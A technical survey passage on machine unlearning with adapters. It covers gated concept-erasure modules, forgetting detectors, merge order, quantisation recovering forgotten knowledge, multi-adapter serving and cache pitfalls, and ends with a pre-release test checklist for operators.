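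Training combines two losses. Let ε(c) be the base model's noise prediction for a concept c, and ε_M(c) its prediction with the module active. The *erasing loss* moves the target concept towards and then past a surrogate, which is an empty prompt by default:

L_era = E‖ε_M(c_tar) − [ε(c_sur) − η(ε(c_tar) − ε(c_sur))]‖²

With η = 0, the module would learn to treat "Snoopy" like an empty prompt. The default, η = 1, moves the training target past the empty prompt's prediction, away from the original one. If one coordinate of the prediction is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "Snoopy", the target for "Snoopy" is −0.1, which is as far below 0.2 as the original was above it.

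The *anchoring loss* keeps other concepts where they were:

L_anc = E‖ε_M(c) − ε(c)‖², with c drawn in proportion to (1 − |cos(c, c_tar)|)^α

The full training loss is L_era + λL_anc, with λ usually 1,000. At the default α of 1, training samples a concept with a cosine of 0.2 to the target eight times as often as one with a cosine of 0.9. It therefore protects distant concepts and lets near-synonyms be erased along with the target. The anchoring loss works as a retain loss without retained images, but like a retain loss, it doesn't protect what only a descendant has learned.

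When someone generates an image, the gate sets the module's strength from the prompt:

γ(p) = max(s_f, s_t)

Here s_f is the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name according to CLIP's text encoder, and s_t is the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a long prompt about a swirling night sky "in the style of Van Gogh". Its s_f is only 0.46, but the prompt contains the whole name, so γ is 1.

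The formula rarely sets the gate to zero, so a prompt with a similarity of 0.2 still gets a fifth of the erasure. Token overlap can also activate the module on unrelated prompts. If "Van Gogh" is two tokens, a prompt for a delivery van shares one of them, and the module runs at half strength or more.

### How much the gate contributes

The table shows the effect of anchoring and the gate when Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches the word "Mickey", so a lower score means more erasure. The other columns give the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between images made with and without the module, where a lower distance means less unwanted change.

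| Version | Mickey, CLIP score | SpongeBob, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 71.94 | – | – | – |
| Neither | 45.68 | 120.97 | 37.80 | 60.61 |
| Anchoring only | 53.67 | 57.35 | 16.52 | 27.29 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 44.54 | 17.69 | 28.34 |
| Both | 63.04 | 36.02 | 7.40 | 10.67 |

Either protection alone cuts the change to dogs and legislators by more than half, and using both cuts the remaining change by more than half. *SPEED* (2025), a later paper on concept erasure, independently found the same pattern. Removing the gate made the FID of non-target concepts rise rapidly.

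Erasure also gets weaker, and it is unclear why the gate contributes to this. Every prompt that names Mickey should give γ = 1, which is the same as having no gate, yet adding the gate to the anchored module raised Mickey's score from 53.67 to 63.04. Lyu and colleagues attribute the differences in score to the rest of the image, such as the background, and show samples in which Mickey is gone. That doesn't explain why a fully open gate would change the background.

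The gate also doesn't keep damage from adding up when several modules are used. The FID for Pikachu was 18.6 with Snoopy erased, 26.7 with Snoopy and Mickey erased, and 33.2 with SpongeBob erased as well. Prompts for Pikachu probably open all three gates partly. The fine-tuning method ESD did far more damage, with an FID of 137.2 after the same three erasures, but it also removed the three characters more thoroughly.

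### Carrying the module to community models

Lyu and colleagues move an SPM to another model by attaching it to that model's weights W̃ without retraining. They took SPMs trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used them on v1.5 and three popular community models (Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8). These are complete models with no separate task adapter, but W̃ can be written as W + Δ, where Δ is the change from later training, so the layer computes the same kind of sum as it would with two stacked adapters.

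The evidence that this works consists of sample images. In eight pairs of images for a module that erases cats, the cats vanish or turn into human-like figures, often with cat ears. A module that erases nudity also suppressed it on Chilloutmix. Lyu and colleagues report no erasure scores or FIDs for the transferred modules, so they do not quantify restoration or the damage to what the community models do well.

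One of their failure cases looks like restoration. On a community model, the nudity module clothed the characters only when the researchers raised its strength from 1.0 to 2.0. However, their general settings for nudity already list a strength of 2.0, so the case doesn't establish that the community model needed a higher strength than the base model. They also show a false alarm that depends on the model. When a prompt mentioned Mickey but the original model didn't draw him, the module still changed the image.

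The figures they do give for reuse are for time. Training one module takes 1.2 hours on an A100 graphics processor, however many models will use it. For twenty concepts on five models, with sixty prompts each, they estimate a total of 24.5 hours, compared with 70.25 for ESD, which has to start again for every model. By the same formulas, ESD is faster for a single model, with about 14 hours of training against 24, so the modules save time only from the second model onward. Each module also adds 0.15 seconds to the 3 seconds an image normally takes, so running twenty doubles the generation time.

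### Running the module without its gate

An SPM has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA, so ordinary image software can load it as one, but the software then applies a fixed coefficient and ignores the gate. CivitAI warns in its code repository for these modules that the gate is inactive when they are loaded this way and that the effect on other concepts is relatively higher. In the Mickey test, the "anchoring only" row shows the results without the gate. The FID for dogs rises from 7.40 to 16.52, and Mickey's own score falls further.

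CivitAI, which runs a site for sharing image models and generating pictures, describes training several SPMs on distinct concepts and merging them into one, as people do with LoRAs, to moderate its own generator. The repository contains no measurements of the merged module. After merging, a single coefficient controls all the SPMs, so a prompt can no longer switch on one concept's erasure without the rest. This could still be a reasonable choice for moderation, since producing a prohibited image is much worse than slightly altering a harmless one.

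The repository also includes settings for training SPMs on Pony Diffusion, a fine-tuned descendant of Stable Diffusion. CivitAI doesn't explain why, but it would have little use for these settings if it fully trusted SPMs trained on Stable Diffusion to work on models fine-tuned from it.

### Detecting forgotten text

Gao and colleagues, whose penalty for separating successive forgetting requests came up earlier, pair their adapter with a detector that is a language model in its own right. They call the whole system O3. The adapter has rank 8, runs on LLaMA2-7b, and learns to give refusals or random answers. The detector is RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, with its own low-rank adapter for each request. It works as follows:

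1. Train the detector on the forget set with 15 percent of the tokens masked, so that its internal representations become specific to that text.
2. For a new input, measure at every layer how far its representation lies from the average forget example, allowing for the spread of the examples, and how similar it is to the nearest one.
3. Compare these scores with a boundary fitted around the scores of the forget set.
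4. Convert the distance from the boundary into a weight for the adapter. If there have been several requests, use the largest weight that any of their detectors gives.

No step uses retained data. That suits an operator who doesn't know which tasks will arrive, but it means the detector is never trained on harmless inputs that closely resemble forgotten ones. Taking the largest weight also makes false alarms more common as detectors are added. If ten detectors each raised a false alarm on 1 percent of task inputs, independently, about 9.6 percent of those inputs would trigger at least one.

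After three rounds of forgetting on TOFU, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 85.3 to 15.5 percent. Accuracy on retained authors fell only from 85.8 to 84.9 percent, and on world facts from 86.3 to 86.1. Forgetting was much weaker on CLINC150, where the model sorts requests by intent. After three rounds, the model still classified 40.6 percent of the forgotten requests correctly, down from 99.9. These scores don't separate the detector's misses from the adapter's failures. The system increased computation at inference by 5.6 percent.

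The published formula for the weight has a problem. It is

w = σ(10·[1 − |p − p′|])

where σ is the sigmoid function, and p and p′ are two probabilities that come close together for a typical forget example and move apart for an unrelated input. The bracket therefore runs from 1 down to 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, an input that has nothing to do with the forget set would still get half of the forgetting adapter. Gao and colleagues write that the adapter should be detached when the weight is low, and accuracy on world facts stayed exactly at the base model's 86.3 through the first two rounds. Their code probably includes a shift or a cut-off that the formula leaves out. Anyone who builds the gate from the paper should check what weight ordinary inputs receive.

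### Looking up the subject by name

In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) propose LUMoE, a hard-gated method for models that take images and text. They divided their forgetting requests into four tasks, one covering animals and planets and another mostly buildings and companies, and trained a separate adapter to refuse questions about each. The router, a commercial model called GLM-4V-Plus, identifies the subject from the image and question. If the subject is on a forget list, the system loads that list's adapter. If it isn't, or if the router returns "None" because the subject is uncertain, the original model responds.

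On LLaVA-7B, the gated model scored between 0.95 and 1.00 for refusing forgotten questions and between 0.88 and 0.94 for answering retained ones. Without the gate, refusal training on one task after another left the score for retained questions between 0.19 and 0.27. But the gate doesn't explain the whole difference between the two models. After the first task alone, the ungated model scored 0.56 for refusals and the gated one 1.00. A gate can't make an adapter refuse more often than it does when it is always on, so the adapters must have differed too. A gated adapter could refuse every question it receives and rely on the router to send it only the questions to be forgotten. Nearly all errors would then be routing errors.

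A router's average accuracy can hide mistakes that fall mostly on one task. Two smaller open routers chose correctly 97.1 and 98 percent of the time, but on the second task the score for retained questions was 0.64 with one and 0.73 with the other, compared with 0.88 with GLM-4V-Plus. Scores on the other tasks barely changed. The second task's retained subjects were all cartoons, and its forget list included *Tom and Jerry* and *Dragon Ball*, so the routers may have mistaken one cartoon for another.

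GPT-4o had the opposite problem as the router. Its refusal score fell to 0.81 and 0.86 on the two tasks that consisted mostly of people, perhaps because it avoids naming people in photographs. When the router returns "None", the question goes to the original model, which can still answer it. Li, Chi and colleagues chose this default to protect ordinary use. An operator more concerned about missed refusals could send uncertain inputs to the forgetting adapter instead.

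Routing takes about 2 seconds per question, and attaching an adapter already in memory takes about 4 seconds more. The gate also needs a stored list of what the model should not discuss. If the list names people who asked for their data to be removed, it needs protecting too.

### Using the adapters' own response

A gate could do without an outside detector if the adapters' updates showed which of them suits an input. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, use this idea to choose among task adapters. Their method, LoGo, runs the prompt once with every adapter attached and records each adapter's update to the query projection in the last transformer block, at the last token. The score s_i is either the norm of that update or the inverse of its entropy. LoGo keeps the twenty adapters with the highest scores and gives each the weight

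w_i = s_i / Σ s_j

LoGo was tested on three language models, with 260 task adapters trained for each. On eight reasoning tasks with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the base model averaged 27.3 percent, and the two versions of LoGo averaged 38.3 and 40.0. AdapterSoup, which compares the text of the input with each adapter's training data, did better, at 42.5. On some other kinds of task, LoGo scored up to 3.6 percent higher than methods that need training.

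None of these adapters was for forgetting, and the weights would work poorly for one that was, because they add up to 1 and a strong response from the task adapter therefore lowers the forgetting adapter's weight. In the two-dimensional example, the forgetting adapter's update on the forgotten input has a norm of 1 and the task adapter's has a norm of 0.67, so LoGo's norm version would give them weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The output would keep 0.52 of the fact, compared with 0.3 when both adapters run at full strength. In a large pool, the forgetting adapter might not be among the top twenty.

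A norm is also a doubtful sign of relevance, because some adapters have large norms on every input. Lee, Das and colleagues show that adapters respond most strongly to data similar to their own task. But they rescaled each adapter's norms to run from 0 to 1 before making that comparison, while the selection uses the raw norms. For a forgetting adapter, it would be safer to set a threshold from the adapter's norms on forgotten and ordinary inputs, compare each new norm with it, and leave the task adapter's weight unchanged.

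### Whether the detector still works on a descendant

A task adapter changes the activations in later layers, so it can change the decisions of a detector that uses them. Suppose the detector computes a score v·h from an activation h and switches the forgetting adapter on when the score exceeds a threshold b. If the task adapter changes h by u, the score changes by v·u, and the decision flips if this moves the score across b.

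In the earlier bypass example, the task adapter changed the activation from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6), and 0.6 of the fact survived the forgetting adapter. A detector with v = (1, 0) and b = 0.5 would score that question at 0.4 instead of 1, so the gate would stay shut and the whole fact would survive. The shift that weakened the forgetting adapter also keeps it from switching on, so an operator can't count on either the adapter or the detector to work when the other fails.

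When the detector needs the base model's activations, the operator can run the prompt through the base with both adapters off, read the detector's score, and then generate the answer with the adapters on. The score is then the same whichever task adapter follows. This requires a second pass over the prompt but no extra work to generate the answer. LoGo's probe, by contrast, runs with all the adapters attached, so its scores can change whenever someone adds one to the pool.

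The detectors in SPM, O3 and LUMoE avoid the problem because separate models or text encoders process the input. As long as the operator leaves the detector unchanged, a prompt gets the same score on every descendant, but descendants may respond to it differently. Someone could train an image adapter to link pictures of Mickey Mouse to an invented word. A prompt with that word would then produce Mickey, but the SPM gate would stay mostly shut because it responds to the name or something close to it. Likewise, a clinical adapter might recognize an abbreviation, absent from the forget set, for the old dosing guideline.

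Prompt-based gates can also miss content that appears only later in a long answer. A request to summarise a patient's treatment may not mention the guideline, but the model may bring it up halfway through. Scoring the text again as the answer grows would catch some of these cases, but it would take more computation and create more chances for a false alarm.

Gao et al. and Li, Chi et al. tested their gates on the models whose knowledge they wanted to suppress, without a separately trained task adapter. An operator should therefore measure both error rates again for each descendant. The questions about forgotten material should use the task's wording and abbreviations, and the harmless inputs should come from the part of the task closest to the forget set.

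## Order of training, merging and serving

An operator who has both adapters and has chosen their coefficients can merge both into the base weights, merge one and run the other on top, or run both unmerged. With ordinary LoRA, all three options produce nearly the same model. The order of training matters much more, because training fits an adapter to whatever else is running at the time.

### Merging ordinary adapters

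Let ΔF = s_F·B_F·A_F be the forgetting adapter's update to one weight matrix and ΔT = s_T·B_T·A_T the task adapter's. Then

(W₀ + ΔF)x + ΔT·x = (W₀ + ΔT)x + ΔF·x = W₀x + ΔF·x + ΔT·x

A provider can therefore merge the forgetting adapter into the base and serve existing task adapters on the result without retraining them. Merging stops a client from switching the forgetting adapter off, but it also rules out a gate. A task adapter adds the same update whether the forgetting adapter is merged or stacked, so merging doesn't change how much forgotten material the task adapter restores or how much task performance is lost.

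The equation leaves out rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding less than half of that to a stored weight leaves it unchanged after rounding. An update with a norm of 0.1, spread evenly over a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, changes each weight by about 0.000024. Merging would erase this update wherever the weights are near 0.02 or larger, but running the adapter separately would preserve it.

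Real updates can be this small. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports a total norm of 1.07 for one public adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, or about 0.19 per block if the update is spread evenly over the model's 32 transformer blocks. Some of an update this small would survive merging, because floating-point values are closer together near smaller weights, but the operator should test the merged model itself.

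### Where the order of merging matters

UUE, the projection method by Wang and colleagues, multiplies the output of a block's feed-forward part by (I + E). If a task adapter has changed the last matrix in that part, the output is

(I + E)(W₀ + ΔT)x = W₀x + ΔT·x + E·W₀·x + E·ΔT·x

The last term is a cross term, in which the forgetting adapter acts on the task adapter's output. An operator loses this term by first folding UUE into the weights, which replaces W₀ with (I + E)W₀, and then adding the task adapter.

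In the two-dimensional example, E subtracts the first coordinate.

| Arrangement | Output on the forgotten input (1, 0) | Output on the task input (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task adapter alone | (1.3, 0.6) | (1.1, 1.8) |
| UUE running after the adapted layer | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1.8) |
| UUE folded in first, task adapter on top | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.5, 1.8) |

The cross term removes the 0.3 that the task adapter would otherwise restore, but it also removes more of what the task may need. To merge both adapters and keep the cross term, an operator must merge the task adapter first.

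DoRA, a variant of LoRA, stores a length for each column of the weight matrix. It adds its low-rank update to the column w and then rescales the result to the stored length m:

w′ = m · (w + Δw) / ‖w + Δw‖

Suppose a column of the base weights is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a forgetting adapter suppresses a fact by halving the column to (1.5, 2). If the operator merges that adapter and then applies a DoRA task adapter with magnitude m = 5 and no low-rank change to this column, DoRA rescales the column to length 5, which returns it to (3, 4) and undoes the forgetting. The operator can avoid this by computing DoRA's change on the original base and adding that change to the merged weights, but the change usually has full rank, so it can't be saved as a small adapter.

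Some merging methods also depend on order by design. Aharon and colleagues tried one that removes from each new update the output directions that earlier updates use. With four task adapters, it scored 63.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 61.5 percent for plain addition. In the running example, merging the forgetting adapter first removes the fact completely on the forgotten input. Merging the task adapter first weakens the forgetting update from (−1, 0) to (−0.8, 0.4), and half of the fact returns.

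Rounding between merges can also erase the adapters' updates. Suppose the format allows only multiples of 0.1, a base weight is 0.50, the forgetting adapter adds 0.04 and the task adapter adds 0.03. Rounding after each merge gives 0.5 both times, so both updates are lost. Adding both updates before rounding gives 0.57, which rounds to 0.6.

### Quantising a model that has forgotten

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. A simple version rounds each weight w in a block to

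Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. The step Δ is 16 times larger at 4 bits than at 8.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first reported, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, that rounding a model's weights can bring forgotten knowledge back. With unlearning methods that also protect retained knowledge, the models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 percent after 4-bit quantisation. The researchers think this happens because unlearning changes the weights so little that most of them round to the same values as before.

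An update smaller than the 4-bit rounding step can survive on average if the original weights are spread evenly between the grid points. With a step of 0.1, an update of 0.02 pushes about one weight in five over a rounding boundary. Each of those weights moves by 0.1 and the others stay put, so the average change is still 0.02, but with a lot of noise added. The update disappears completely only if the base weights already sit on the 4-bit grid, because then none of them crosses a boundary. An operator should therefore merge into the unrounded base, not into an already quantised copy.

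*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) places more emphasis on the shape of the forget loss. If forgetting holds only in a narrow region of weight space, even small rounding errors can push the model out of it. On news articles from the unlearning benchmark MUSE, the paper's models retained about 13 percent of the target knowledge before 4-bit quantisation and 54 percent afterwards.

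Quantisation can also undo the side effects of unlearning. In one of the paper's runs, which combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text, quantising to 4 bits raised the score for forgotten knowledge from 28.9 to 50.1 and the score for retained knowledge from 34.2 to 47.7. The paper's remedy simulates rounding of the most sensitive weights during training and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. It held the forgotten score at 28.3, but the retained score was only 32.8.

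Low-rank training might help forgetting survive rounding because it usually uses a higher learning rate and can make larger changes. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), merging each forgetting adapter into the base before rounding. The table shows knowledge scores when the model had to forget the Harry Potter novels but remember related fan-written articles. Both methods included a loss that protected the retained text.

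| Training | Forgotten novels, 16-bit → 4-bit | Retained articles, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| Gradient ascent, adapter | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| NPO, all weights | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| NPO, adapter | 36.6 → 36.6 | 59.7 → 58.1 |

The adapters lost less retained knowledge to rounding than the fully trained models did. But the forgotten knowledge didn't return in the fully trained models either, so these runs can't show that adapters prevent its return. The NPO adapter's score of 36.6 at 4 bits matches the quantised original's, so on this measure the 4-bit model had forgotten nothing. It copied the novels' text much less, though, with a score of 20.3 compared with 94.8.

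The studies may disagree partly because their models had forgotten different amounts. On the news articles, Abitante and colleagues' fully trained gradient-ascent model with the same kind of retain loss still scored 57.0 before quantisation, compared with 63.7 for the original model, so there was little forgetting for quantisation to undo.

The effect of quantization also depends on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that on MUSE, quantizing to 4 bits raised all four forget scores for SimNPO, one of them from 0 to 71.3, and lowered all four for RMU. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of forgotten content at 8 or 4 bits for its own method, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability.

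### Rounding the adapter itself

An operator can also quantise the base and run the forgetting adapter beside it. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained rank-16 forgetting adapters on a 4-bit version of LLaMA-3-8B, then simulated rounding the adapters' weights to 4 bits. With gradient ascent, this rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 0.028 to 0.262. With GradDiff, which adds a retain loss, it raised accuracy from 0.008 to 0.151, even though GradDiff had produced the most forgetting before rounding.

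Accuracy fell from 0.070 to 0.014 when the gradient-ascent adapter was merged and the whole model was then loaded in a 4-bit format called NF4. The two tests used different rounding schemes as well as different arrangements, so they don't prove that merging caused the improvement. Keeping the adapter in 16 bits avoids the simulated loss and takes little memory.

Khan and Sohel's results don't support their conclusion that 8-bit rounding is harmless. Their simulated 8-bit scores are zero for every method, including some that had left forget accuracy near 0.6. Rounding should not make a model forget what unlearning failed to remove, so the simulation probably damaged the models in some other way. In a separate test with real 8-bit software, the merged gradient-ascent model's accuracy rose from 0.070 to 0.110.

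None of these quantisation studies ran a separate task adapter. Both the forgetting and the task adapter's effect on it may change with precision, so the operator has to repeat the four-way comparison at the precision used in service.

### Three orders of training

A provider can train both adapters independently on the base, train the task adapter with the forgetting adapter active, or train the forgetting adapter with the task adapter active. The two-dimensional example shows what each order can correct. The aim is to remove the fact entirely for the forgotten input (1, 0) and keep the first coordinate at 1.1 for the task input (0.6, 0.8).

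| Training order | Fact remaining (aim: 0) | Task coordinate (aim: 1.1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Task adapter trained with forgetting active | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| Forgetting adapter trained with the task active | 0 | 1.1 |

When the two adapters are trained independently, neither can compensate for the other, but both stay portable. The provider can replace the shared forgetting adapter without retraining any task adapter. Outside developers can train task adapters without having access to the forget set or even knowing that a forgetting adapter exists.

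Training the task adapter with the forgetting adapter active can recover task performance. In this example, training changes the task adapter's b vector from (0.5, 1) to (1.1, 1), which brings the task coordinate back to 1.1. The same change more than doubles how much of the forgotten fact the task adapter restores, because nothing in the task data penalises restoring it. Adding a forget loss would help, but every task developer would then need the forget set, which may contain material the provider doesn't want to distribute.

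This order also ties the task adapter to one version of the forgetting adapter. Without the forgetting adapter, the task coordinate in the example rises to 1.7 instead of 1.1. A new forgetting request may therefore require retraining every task adapter. Merging the forgetting adapter into the base before task training does not change this, because the task adapter is trained on top of the same combined weights.

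Studies of fine-tuning after unlearning come closest to testing this order. Khan and Sohel fine-tuned their forgetting models for 50 steps on 200 general instructions. Forget accuracy rose from 0.028 to 0.436 with gradient ascent and from 0.011 to 0.222 with SalUn, which changes only the weights most important to the forget set. They don't specify whether this training changed the forgetting adapter itself or added a new one. If it changed the forgetting adapter, the result is weaker evidence of how a pair behaves when that adapter stays frozen.

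Training the forgetting adapter last lets its developer include both forgotten questions and task examples in the loss. In the example, training can produce a = (1, −0.75) and b = (−1.3, 0), which removes the whole fact and has no effect on the task input. But the adapter now adds 0.98 to the first coordinate on another input, (0, 1), which could harm a different task. On the base model alone, it pushes the fact's coordinate past zero to −0.3. The forgetting adapter may work only with this task adapter, so the provider gives up the savings of sharing one forgetting adapter across tasks.

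No study discussed so far compares all three orders on the same adapters. A provider with many descendants could start by training the adapters independently, then train a dedicated forgetting adapter only for the pairs that fail their tests. This limits the extra work and keeps the other task adapters portable.

### Serving two adapters on one request

A server that hosts many descendants keeps one copy of the base in memory and applies a different adapter to each request. Punica and S-LoRA, two research systems from 2023, process these requests in batches. All the tokens in a batch pass through the shared W₀, and each request's tokens also pass through the A and B matrices of its own adapter. Using a forgetting adapter with a task adapter requires a separate feature, which is adding two adapters for the same request.

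Whether vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, PEFT or Diffusers can apply several adapters at once with separate coefficients to a given model depends on the installed version and how the operator runs it. The operator should look for a documented way to do this and then test it, because the output may still look normal if the program accepts two adapter names but applies only one.

A reliable test is to compute W₀x + ΔF·x + ΔT·x at every layer for a few prompts and compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the server's. They should agree up to rounding. The comparison also shows whether the server used a wrong coefficient or added the adapters' factors separately.

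If the server allows only one adapter per request, the operator can concatenate the two adapters into one. Adapters of rank 8 and 16 combine into one of rank 24. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the combined adapter has 24 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 196,608 parameters, about 1.2 percent of the matrix's 16.8 million. After folding s_F and s_T into the B matrices, the operator must set the new adapter's α to 24 so that α/r is 1. Leaving α at 16 would apply both updates at two-thirds of their intended strength.

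| Arrangement | What the request must name | Can a gate control forgetting? | If the request names no adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate adapters | Both | Yes | The plain base answers |
| One concatenated adapter | The combined adapter | Only by switching to a file without the forgetting part | The plain base answers |
| Forgetting adapter merged into the base | The task adapter | No | The base answers with forgetting active |

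Concatenating the forgetting adapter with each of a hundred task adapters stores it a hundred times. Replacing the forgetting adapter then means rebuilding all hundred files, though not retraining them. Merging it into the base instead requires only one new set of base weights, but an operator who also serves clients without the forgetting adapter has to keep a second full copy of the base.

### Cached text and missing adapters

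While a language model writes an answer, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them. Servers can also reuse these vectors across requests that begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. The vectors depend on the adapters that were active when the model computed them.

If a server caches a prompt without the forgetting adapter and then switches the adapter on, only the new tokens pass through the adapter, and they can still attend to cached keys and values that carry the forgotten fact. In the earlier attention example, the adapter lowered the fact's score difference from 2 to −4 and its share of attention from 88 to 2 percent. Suppose 2 of those 6 points come from changes to the new token's query and 4 from changes to the fact's key. With the old key still in the cache, the difference falls only to 0 and the fact keeps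 50 percent of the attention.

The server should reuse cached vectors only when the base, every active adapter and every coefficient are the same. Labeling the vectors with only the task adapter's name is not enough. If a gate opens partway through a conversation, the server has to process the earlier text again. It also has to clear the cache when an adapter file is replaced under the same name.

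A request can also run without the forgetting adapter for simpler reasons. The client may name only the task adapter, or the server may respond to a failed download by running the adapters that did load. The answers would still be fluent, so nobody may notice until one contains the forgotten material. It is safer for the server to add the forgetting adapter itself and reject the request if the adapter is missing. The server's log should record which adapters ran, since the request lists only the adapters the client asked for.

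### Checking the base and the adapter files

An adapter can load without an error and still be useless. Aharon and colleagues propose checking, before merging, that the adapter's settings name exactly the intended base model and that the total norm of its update, √(Σ‖sBA‖²) over all adapted matrices, exceeds 1.0. Only 6 of the 80 public adapters they found by searching for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 passed both checks. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had a norm close to zero.

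Many of the rejected Mistral adapters were for version 0.1 or 0.2 and may work well on those versions, so the rejections don't mean that more than 90 percent of public adapters are broken. But an operator who searches by model family could easily load an adapter onto the wrong version.

When Aharon and colleagues added an adapter made for Llama-3 to four correctly matched adapters on Llama-3.1, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.5 to 38.1 percent. A quick test on ten short prompts didn't reveal the problem, because the mismatched adapter changed the model's next-token predictions about as much as the correct ones did. An adapter that had almost no effect was easier to detect. Its file was 160 megabytes, but its update had a norm of only 0.02 and never changed the model's top prediction.

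An empty forgetting adapter would not reduce task performance, and an empty task adapter would not restore any forgotten knowledge, so either could make the pair's results look good. The operator can catch either problem by testing each adapter alone before measuring the pair.

The norm threshold is less reliable for forgetting adapters. One of the four adapters that Aharon and colleagues accepted barely passed, with a norm of 1.07, and a forgetting adapter for a single fact might need an even lower norm. A low norm is therefore a reason to test the adapter rather than reject it outright.

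A base model's name doesn't reliably identify its weights, because someone can publish identical weights under another name or different weights under the same one. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, identifies the exact file. Aharon and colleagues record hashes for the adapters and part of the base, and they compare the tokenizer files, which determine how the model splits text into tokens. An operator can go further and hash all the weight files.

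Merging the forgetting adapter creates a new base with a new hash, but the task adapters still refer to the original base. The operator needs a record linking the merged base to the original weights, the forgetting adapter and its coefficient. Without it, someone may load the forgetting adapter again on top of the merged base. In the two-dimensional example, the second copy lowers the first coordinate from 0 to −1 on the forgotten input and doubles the damage to task inputs.

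The single-adapter tests also help explain a loss that appears after merging. Aharon and colleagues' four matched adapters lowered GSM8K accuracy by 10.5 points when merged. Individually, they changed it by −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points, a total of −10.6, so almost the whole loss could come from the individual adapters, with little or no interaction between them. Adding the separate effects doesn't always predict the merged result. On Mistral, two adapters had separate effects of +2.9 and −13.3 points, but the merged model lost only 5.1.

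### Testing a pair before release

The operator should set limits for restoration, loss of task performance and the final forgotten score before seeing any results. The tests below start with the one that needs the least compute, and a failure at any step stops the release.

1. Check the hashes of the base, the tokenizer and both adapters. Record the coefficients, the numerical precision and the version of the serving program.
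2. Test each adapter alone. The forgetting adapter must lower the forgotten score on the base, and the task adapter must improve the task.
3. Load the pair in the actual serving program and compare its next-token probabilities with the directly computed sum. For UUE or DoRA, use the formula for that method instead.
4. Run the four-way comparison at the precision used in service. Include paraphrases of the forgotten questions and questions in the task's own format, and test the retain set with both adapters active.
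5. Repeat the forgotten questions with an empty cache and with a cache that other adapters have filled. Mix in requests for other descendants, and switch the gate during a conversation if the system has one.
6. Leave out the forgetting adapter, misspell its name and make its file unavailable. The server should refuse to answer each time, unless the forgetting adapter is already part of the base.
7. Test the final settings on new questions that played no part in choosing them. If the model answers none of 300 forgotten questions correctly, the true rate could still be about 1 percent.
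8. Release the pair with its record of files and settings. A change to the base, either adapter, a coefficient, the precision or the serving program makes it a new pair, and the tests start again from step 1.
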